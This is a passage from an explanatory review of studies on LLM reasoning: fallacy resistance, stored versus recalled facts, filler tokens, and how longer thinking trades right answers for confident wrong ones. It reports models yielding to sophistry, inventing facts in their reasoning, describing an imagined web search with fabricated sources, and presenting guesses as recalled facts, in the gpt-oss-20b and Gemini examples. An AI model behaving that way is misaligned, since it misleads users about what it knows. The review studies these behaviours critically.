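By this measure, o3-mini and R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o and V3. They scored higher on Xu and colleagues' main classification score, which subtracts points for wrong labels. At least part of o3-mini's advantage comes from giving fewer labels.

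Claude 3.7 is the only model that the researchers tested with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning on, it found the correct label more often for the Reddit questions, but it also gave about 3.7 labels per question, up from 3.0, and longer lists are more likely to include the right answer by luck. The 7-point average gain also counts every fallacy type equally, including those with very few examples. On "improper transposition", Claude fell from 67 percent to 0, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only three such questions. The results are more reliable for common types such as false premises, where Claude rose from 64 to 82 percent, and equivocation, where it rose from 66 to 81 percent. Reasoning probably helped with these, though the extra labels make it hard to say how much.

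Claude 3.7 dates from February 2025. Singh and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but only with reasoning off. A tester could now compare the two settings on a model that allows both, such as GPT-6 Sol, but would need more questions than these studies used. Suppose that 30 percent of answers change between the two conditions, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point gain. The number of questions needed is roughly

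n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 / 0.04² ≈ 1,470,

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The 232 statements that Wang and colleagues used would reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more.

### Talking a model out of a true answer

Naming a fallacy is easier when the question states that there is one. In ordinary use, a model may be given a bad argument without warning and have to judge whether to accept it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested this second situation with LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten fallacious arguments against the true answer.

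One question asks for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. The test has three stages:

1. The researchers ask the question. If the model gets it wrong, they drop the question, because the model has no true belief to lose.
2. They state the false claim without any argument, for instance that silicon is the most abundant element. If the model accepts it, they drop the question here too.
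3. They give up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim and ask the question again after each one. A hasty generalisation might point out that the ground is covered in sand, and that sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

The score is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after all three arguments. An answer of "unsure" counts as resisting. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, resists the bare claim on 70 of them, and resists the arguments on 49, its score is 49/70, or 70 percent.

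Larger models resisted fallacies more often. Llama 3.1 resisted them an average of 60 percent of the time with 8 billion parameters and 77 percent with 405 billion. Some fallacies still worked on the largest version, which resisted only 29 percent of the time when the argument used a word in two senses.

Shen and colleagues then compared GPT-4's direct answers with its chain-of-thought answers on one of the four groups of questions. Reasoning raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percent. The largest gain, 13.16 percent, was for straw man arguments, which misrepresent the opposing view and attack the misrepresentation. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the causal reading, because the model gave fewer wrong answers with the same weights.

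Appeals to authority were the exception, as GPT-4's resistance to them fell by 1.87 with reasoning. Shen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the model defer more to authority, but the group had only 488 questions, so the fall amounts to about nine answers at most and may well be chance. The safer conclusion is that reasoning didn't help.

GPT-4's resistance to appeals to authority also varied a lot between question groups. It was 39 percent in the group used for the reasoning test and 71 to 79 percent in the other three, although authority was GPT-4's weakest point in all four.

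Reasoning might fail here partly because it can't check a source. The test arguments mix true facts from Wikipedia with false ones that DeepSeek-R1 made up, so an appeal to authority may cite invented research. A model can spot a straw man by comparing two statements in the text, but to reject an invented expert it has to rely on its own memory over the citation or look the expert up. GPT-4 had the right answer in memory, so in principle it could have rejected the citation without looking anything up, but a longer chain of thought doesn't show whether its memory or the citation is more reliable.

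The comparison is also less exact than it looks, because the two conditions may be scored on different questions. The score leaves out questions that GPT-4 fails in the first two stages, and a chain of thought may change which ones those are. If reasoning helps GPT-4 answer some hard questions correctly at first, those questions enter the score, and they may be the ones on which GPT-4 is easiest to persuade. A paired comparison would use only the questions that GPT-4 passed in both stages under both conditions.

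Shen and colleagues also examined two cases in which Llama 3.1 8B gave way to an argument. They translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembled. In layers 20 to 25, these were words such as "None" and "neither", and in later layers the wrong answer replaced them. The researchers interpret the "None" stage as a conflict between the stored fact and the argument. If that is right, it resembles the conflict that some psychologists think prompts people to slow down, but two cases from one small model are very little evidence.

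### Noticing a fallacy in conversation

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, also removed the factual question. They wrote 1,260 scenes in Chinese, then varied the characters' relationships and personalities to make about 50,000. In each scene, the model plays a character, and another character makes a fallacious argument. The model is not told to look for a fallacy. In one scene about whether high schools should teach philosophy, someone says that a person without philosophical training can't take a correct view of the issue.

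In the first stage, the model replies in character. In the second, an interviewer posing as a close friend asks whether the character would do what the other speaker wanted, and why. GPT-4-Turbo graded each reply as aware if it pointed out that there was a fallacy, named it, or explained what was wrong with the reasoning. Its grades agreed well with those of human raters on 1,200 replies.

Across five models, the average awareness rate was 34 percent after both stages. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the same kinds of scene contained a fallacy, the average F1 was 89 percent. Niu and colleagues conclude that models can spot fallacies but often don't do so unprompted.

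The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks from those numbers, because the two scores measure different things. The F1 figures are consistent with a test that contained only fallacies. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 of 82 percent is what a model gets if it flags 69.6 percent of the fallacies and the test has nothing sound to flag by mistake. When asked, the five models caught 81 percent of the fallacies on average, but a model that called everything a fallacy would have scored 100 percent.

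DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, had the highest awareness rate, 53 percent against 27 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. Niu and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from, and attribute most of its lead to reasoning training. This comparison is better than the one with GPT-4-Turbo because R1 and V3 share an architecture and original training data. But it can't show whether R1 notices more because it writes a trace before each reply or because the extra training made it more inclined to criticise. Running R1 with its trace cut off would help distinguish the two explanations.

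Changing the character assigned to a model affected the awareness rate more than any difference between the models did. Describing GPT-4-Turbo's character as "critical" raised its rate from 27 to 60 percent, while "submissive" lowered it to 9 percent and "insecure" to 5 percent. The weights were the same each time, and the prompts did not ask for more reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo could evidently recognise many of the fallacies it had let pass, so its lower usual rate was partly due to polite or in-role behaviour. "Rational", the description closest to System 2, raised the rate by only 6 points.

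GPT-4-Turbo detected 38 percent of fallacies in scenes where the characters were in conflict, but 18 percent in scenes where they were trying to reach a compromise. It detected emotional appeals least often, at 16 percent, and false dilemmas most often, at 52 percent.

A model's awareness of a fallacy also doesn't closely match its behaviour. In the philosophy scene, the model's character refused to drop the proposal only because it thought philosophy was worth teaching, and it never objected to the personal attack. A test that recorded only the decision would have counted this as resisting the fallacy, as LoFa does when a model keeps its answer.

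Every scene in this study contains a fallacy, so the results don't measure how often a model told to be critical would reject good arguments.

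## Telling a fact the model lacks from one it failed to recall

When DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, it either lacked the date or failed to retrieve it. Reasoning could help only in the second case. An accuracy score counts both as wrong answers, so it can't show how many errors reasoning could fix.

### How WikiProfile separates the two

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test for telling facts a model lacks from facts it failed to recall. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and searched the web to remove any with more than one right answer.

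Two of the ten questions test whether a model has "encoded" the fact, meaning stored it in its weights. Both give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the fact. Four more give no article text and test whether the model "knows" the fact, meaning it can recall it when asked. Two of these follow the direction of the article and two reverse it, with one formal and one casual wording for each direction. The last four repeat these as multiple choice.

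Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out refusals and answers too vague to mark. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two article-text questions, with reasoning off. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. Reasoning stays off in the encoding test because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

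One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article-text questions stop just before Paterson's name. The direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others, and the reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. Suppose a model gets these hypothetical results.

| Question | Correct out of 8, reasoning off | Correct out of 8, reasoning on |
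|---|---|---|
| Continue the article text | 7 | not used |
| Article text, then a question | 8 | not used |
| Direct, formal wording | 6 | 8 |
| Direct, casual wording | 5 | 7 |
| Reverse, formal wording | 1 | 6 |
| Reverse, casual wording | 2 | 5 |

The model counts as encoding the fact because its score of 7/8 is above 0.5. With reasoning off, it doesn't count as knowing the fact, because it scores 1/8 on the formal reverse question. With reasoning on, it does count as knowing it, because its lowest score is 5/8. Calderon and colleagues would class this fact as "recall with thinking".

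### How much models store and how much they recall

The table shows the percentage of facts in each class for three of the models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are reasoning models. Gemma 3 27B is not, so the researchers prompted it for a chain of thought.

| What happened to the fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
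| Encoded, not known either way | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98 percent of the tested facts, and GPT-5 encodes 95 percent. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34 percent (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33 percent). Across the reasoning models tested, reasoning recovers 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the models fail to recall without it, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they haven't encoded.

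GPT-5 fails on 38.5 percent of the facts when it answers directly, and reasoning recovers 22.3 of those points, or 58 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, reasoning recovers 9.1 of 63.8 points, or 14 percent. The System 1 explanation, that a model fails because it answers without reasoning, could therefore cover more than half of GPT-5's failures on this test but few of Gemma's.

The recovery rates probably overstate the benefit of reasoning somewhat, because they count only gains. Some facts that a model knows without reasoning become unknown when it reasons, and the classes in the table don't show those losses. Some facts, especially those with a grade close to 0.5, would also change class if the model answered again.

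The definitions also make recall look worse than it would to most users. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but as known only if the model answers four questions correctly. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the failures involve only the reverse questions, so someone who asked about the fact in the article's direction would still get the right answer. "Encoded" means that the model can produce the fact after reading about 100 words of the Wikipedia article it comes from. Those words may help the model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that aren't guessable.

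The benefit may also depend on training. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, reasoning made right answers more consistent across the eight tries. Asking three of the Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less likely to do so consistently. That looks more like wider guessing than better recall. The two groups also differ in size and training data, so the cause is uncertain.

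### Rare facts and reversed questions

Large models encode obscure facts almost as often as famous ones, but they recall the obscure ones much less reliably. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

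Reversed questions show a similar pattern. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the question kept the article's order, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

Earlier researchers often took the "reversal curse", in which models fail on reversed questions, as a sign that models store a fact in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a model asked which of four bands is linked to Paterson can check each band for the link. This uses the fact in its original direction and doesn't require a stored link from Paterson to the band.

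### Failing on the first word

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that models fail to retrieve facts they have stored. They gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. If the answer is Bobby Paterson, the model might get "Bobby" and have to supply the rest.

On English trivia questions with answers of two or more tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come just from starting the answer for the model. The cue worked best when the model already ranked the right first token highly. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand.

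The cue also narrows the possible answers, since few bassists are called Bobby. But when the models sampled their own reasoning, they solved most of the errors that the cue had corrected without being given any cue, which suggests that they had stored those answers. A wrong first token in a direct answer can therefore keep a model from recalling a fact it has stored.

### Facts that models really do lack

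WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, so its high storage rates may not hold for obscure facts from elsewhere. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some asked for the founding year of a little-known institution, and others for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably answer questions about scientists with only 10 to 50 citations.

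Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Li argues that a model can't deduce facts like these, so it has to use some of its weights to store them.

Li also gives an example of what a model may do when it lacks a fact. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as a hacking contest run by a Chinese university, but invented the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real challenges.

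Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, studied facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They built 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. The three strongest models failed to give at least one documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 percent of questions. But they kept only answers that authoritative sources such as Wikipedia confirmed, so these facts are less obscure than Li's.

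Models gave both documented answers much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both on 45 percent of questions with reasoning and 31 percent without. Reasoning lowered the rate for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models by 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points, but those drops amount to seven and four questions and could easily be chance.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three open-weight models with normal reasoning and with an empty reasoning trace. The empty trace lowered recall by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of trivia and search questions. GPT-OSS-20B answered 60.1 percent of the trivia questions correctly with reasoning and 45.2 percent without it. A much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only about a point from reasoning.

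In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of a hard factual test, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [book]?"

The researchers collected 100 answers to each question in each condition and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n answers are right, then

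pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are right. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2 percent. Pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19 percent, and pass@50 is 75 percent.

The advantage of reasoning in pass@k persisted and often widened as the number of attempts, k, grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning sometimes nearly doubled pass@k. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage would have shrunk, because repeated attempts without reasoning would have found the same answers. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives access to answers that direct replies almost never reach.

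Pass@k also rewards guessing. When the answer is a year, a model that spreads its guesses over twenty plausible years will probably be right at least once in 100 tries. The researchers reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing questions with many possible answers, such as the name of a person's spouse. But a user normally sees only one answer, so a rise in pass@50 does little for them unless pass@1 rises too.

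If reasoning helped by breaking questions into parts, it should help most on complex questions. SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that need reasoning or several steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more on these than on simple ones. But about 90 percent of the questions need only one step, so there were few complex ones and the test could have missed a moderate difference.

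### Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer the question. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right.

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
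| Normal reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the EntityQuestions, so comparisons with it are approximate. Meaningless text seems to provide most of the benefit when the model gives a single answer. The advantage of normal reasoning is clearer when the model gets many tries.

The researchers call this a computational buffer. Every extra token gives the model another pass through its network, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed, even if the words mean nothing. To check whether reasoning mode alone explained the improvement, they also tried a trace with "Let me think." written only once. The long version did better, so length matters. But on SimpleQA-Verified the gains faded once the filler exceeded about 2,048 tokens.

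In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the right year, with reasoning on. The reasoning trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. The repeated filler also produced 2018, while a single "Let me think." produced a wrong year.

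Meaningless text might also help by shifting the numbers inside the network's first layer away from zero. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long strings of slashes before mathematics questions and saw small improvements in all six models they tested. One model's score on 500 problems rose from 72.3 to 74.6 percent. The researchers argue that the slashes cause this shift, and they got similar gains by shifting the numbers directly, without adding text. Nobody has shown the same effect in factual recall. But longer filler could produce a larger shift, so Gekhman's check on length doesn't rule out this explanation.

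### Recalling related facts, true or invented

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the reasoning traces mostly listed candidate answers and related facts, and rarely contained chains of logic. They suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. It resembles a finding in psychology that thinking about one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

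Researchers had a language model extract the facts from each reasoning trace and remove any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, either the remaining facts or, as a control, meaningless text of the same length. The model did clearly better with the facts than with the control, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. When the researchers used the list of facts as the model's reasoning trace, the model matched its full-reasoning performance on EntityQuestions with far less text. The facts still beat the control after the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

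Priming is also risky because the model may invent the facts it writes down. The researchers checked every fact in the traces with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, which would produce a gap in success rates even if the invented facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared correct and flawed traces for the same question and fitted a line relating their success rates. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Noise may explain part of that shortfall, because some success rates come from as few as 10 traces and noisy data tends to flatten a fitted line. So invented facts probably do some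 harm, but much less than the raw gap suggests.

When the researchers kept only traces whose facts were all correct, accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. Applying this filter in practice would require a way to check the facts, such as a web search, but a system that can search could often look up the answer itself. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write useful linking facts before it answers.

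### How far this fits System 2

The System 1 explanation partly holds for factual recall. With its weights unchanged, a model makes fewer errors when it processes a question for longer, and the benefit is greatest where recall is weakest. Kahneman also counts some effortful recall as System 2 work, such as searching memory to identify a surprising sound. Calderon and Sok compare the models' failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but can't produce it. They often find the word by thinking about related things, much as a model can recall a fact by writing down related ones. Neither team claims that models and people share a mechanism.

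The rest of the System 2 account fits these results poorly. In dual-process theory, slow thinking works through steps or catches a mistake in a quick answer. The recall questions need almost no steps, and complex questions didn't benefit more from reasoning. Repeating one empty sentence can't check an answer either. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning which helps recall "need not be deductive or human-interpretable". A person might also remember a name after a pause spent thinking about nothing in particular, but psychologists wouldn't call that deliberation.

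Some cases fall between recall and step-by-step computation. Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it named a ruler called Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers present this as factual priming, and the model also answered correctly with reasoning off when given the related facts. But listing kings until the tenth is also a step-by-step procedure, like spelling out "DEEPSEEK" to count the Ds.

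Tidy logic in a trace is therefore a poor sign that the model recalled a fact correctly. The related facts in the trace are more useful, because the reader can look them up, and a false one is a reason to doubt the answer.

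## Deciding how long a model should think about a factual question

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact that its weights contain, but it's unclear how much reasoning is best. A longer trace may lead to the right answer, or to a guess from a model that would otherwise have said "I don't know."

### Right, wrong and declined

A three-way score can distinguish these outcomes by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions at two effort settings.

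| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 43 |
| Wrong | 15 | 32 |
| Declined | 45 | 25 |

At high effort, the model attempted 20 more questions than at low effort but got only 3 more right, which raised accuracy from 40 to 43 percent. Its wrong answers rose from 15 to 32. The share of attempted questions it answered correctly fell from 73 percent (40/55) to 57 percent (43/75).

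Which setting is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs w points. Low effort then scores 40 − 15w and high effort scores 43 − 32w, so high effort wins only if w is below 3/17, or about 0.18. By the same reasoning, a guess with probability p of being right is worth making only if

p > w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Under accuracy scoring, the penalty w for a wrong answer is zero, so the model should always guess rather than abstain.

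Some tests combine the three counts into one number. The F-score used with SimpleQA, the factual test that SimpleQA-Verified corrects, is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. In the example it falls from 0.52 to 0.49. But an extra guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is above F/2, so a model with an F-score of 0.52 gains from guesses that are right only 27 percent of the time.

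*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter score, which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Declining to answer carries no penalty. On one version of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, but its net score of 20 put it third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 33 because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

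### Fourteen models at several lengths of thought

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured how right and wrong answers change as reasoning models think for longer. They tested 14 models without web search or other tools, and lengthened the reasoning in three ways:

- For GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, they raised the effort setting.
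- For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the thinking budget, which guides how many tokens of reasoning the model writes.
- For five smaller open-weight models, they added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times. Two were Qwen3 models, and three were "R1-Distill" models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.

The questions came from three benchmarks. SimpleQA questions are about single obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions are closer to what people type into a search engine, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". Answering a FRAMES question, such as which Pink Floyd album came out the year Picasso died, requires several facts. The researchers told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left out this instruction for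 GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined over 80 percent of questions when given it.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat as the models reasoned more. On all three benchmarks, o4-mini answered about the same number of questions correctly with more than eight times as much reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points when its reasoning nearly tripled. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort.

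The Gemini models were the exception. Both gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, probably because the smallest budgets cut the reasoning off before it finished. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

The share of all questions answered wrongly changed much more. The table shows the change on SimpleQA, in percentage points, for the models with the clearest trends.

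| Model | Change in wrong answers with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Even after its improvement, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave more wrong answers than other open-weight models of similar size or smaller.

### Why wrong answers rise and fall

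Zhao and colleagues traced the new errors by comparing each model's replies to the same question at two lengths of reasoning. On SimpleQA, 95.0 percent of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two benchmarks, the figure was above 85 percent. Longer reasoning added errors mostly by replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and rarely by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

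Abstention also explains most of the improvements. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined to answer 93.1 percent of the time, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so 88.8 percent of the time. Longer reasoning made these models more cautious but did little to help them recall facts.

These percentages don't show how many of the newly attempted questions a model got right, but GPT-5's scores allow an estimate. At low effort it got 41.4 percent of SimpleQA right and 14.9 percent wrong. Its F-score stayed at about 52 percent while its reasoning grew tenfold, so if wrong answers rose by 9 points, right answers can have risen by only about 2 points. GPT-5 therefore behaved much like the model in the invented example, although its F-score doesn't show this.

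In one case, the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, the model considered several years, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed 2008, 2004 and 2005, then wrote that his CV might list 2005, and then that it recalled a list of Fellows with his name under 2005. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. The only support for 2005 in the trace was the model's own earlier sentences.

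Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error when asked the amount of a bond that a Florida jail recorded in 2006. The correct answer was $3,000. With a 256-token budget, the model ran out of tokens and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, the summary of its reasoning described an imagined web search in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave $2 million.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. In both traces, the model used the extra thinking time to present a guess as a recalled fact.

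The researchers also measured where the final wrong answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7 percent of the way through at low effort and 17.2 percent of the way through at high effort. High-effort traces are over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appears after more tokens at high effort, although the researchers interpret the lower percentage as a sign that the model commits to a guess earlier. The better evidence for confirmation bias is that the model keeps returning to the wrong answer after first mentioning it, often with invented details.

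### Why more thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why accuracy stops rising, based on mutual information. Mutual information, written I(A; X), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. It is 0 if X is no help, and log₂ m if X determines which of m equally likely answers is right.

The argument has four steps:

1. Treat the question as an arbitrary fact, an idea they take from Kalai and colleagues. The right answer A is one of m equally likely candidates, and no other fact gives a clue to it. A stranger's birthday is close to this.
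2. Training may or may not leave information about A in the model's weights. After training, the weights stay fixed.
3. The model writes its reasoning T using only the question and those weights. It can write one long trace or many short ones, but A can influence the text only through the weights.
4. The model's final answer R depends only on the question and T.

The information therefore passes along a chain, from A to the weights, then to T, then to R. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that no step in such a chain can add information about where it started:

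I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; weights).

Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this into a minimum error rate:

P(R is not A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; weights) + 1) / log₂ m.

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the weights contain nothing about the date, the model must fail at least 88 percent of the time, however long it thinks. Blind guessing actually fails 99.7 percent of the time, so the bound is correct but loose. It gets looser if the model knows a little. A model that knows only the month has about 3.6 bits, and the bound allows it to be right up to 54 percent of the time, although guessing a day within that month would succeed only about once in 30 tries.

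This formula counts abstentions as failures, so the minimum share of false answers is the share of questions the model attempts minus its highest possible accuracy. If a model knows nothing about 100 strangers' birthdays and answers 60 of the questions, at least 48 of its answers must be wrong. The theorem doesn't predict how many questions a model will attempt. Zhao and colleagues observed, but did not derive, that longer reasoning often leads models to attempt more.

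The argument also assumes that the model has no outside source of information. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 hard research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

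### Some thinking is usually better than none

The theorem limits a model to what its weights contain, but a direct answer may fall well short of that limit. GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of the WikiProfile facts it had encoded. Zhao and colleagues call a question "compute-limited" if the model has the information but hasn't yet extracted it, and "information-limited" if it doesn't have enough information. More thinking can help only with compute-limited questions.

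They compared six models with brief thinking and with thinking off (or, for GPT-5, at its near-zero "minimal" setting). The table shows SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
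| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

GPT-5 fits the System 1 explanation best. An average of 477 tokens of reasoning doubled its right answers and cut its wrong ones by more than a third. Most of the benefit came from this initial reasoning. Going from low to high effort then raised accuracy by about 2 points and the error rate by about 9.

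With thinking on, the Qwen3 models recalled no more, but they declined to answer far more often and so made fewer false statements, which benefits users. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Gemini added 9.8 right answers for every 19.0 wrong ones it added, so thinking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Claude's result is less certain because its prompt with thinking on also included an instruction to use its whole token budget.

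The gains were larger on FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6 to 64.9 percent. One question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as a birth year of 1958 and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

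A user can also use extra computation to make several separate attempts and take a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues tested this with five models and found that voting over 15 attempts reduced wrong answers for all of them, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, because the vote mainly led to more abstentions. For a user who mostly wants to avoid false statements, voting was the safer way to use the tokens.

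### Rewards for guessing

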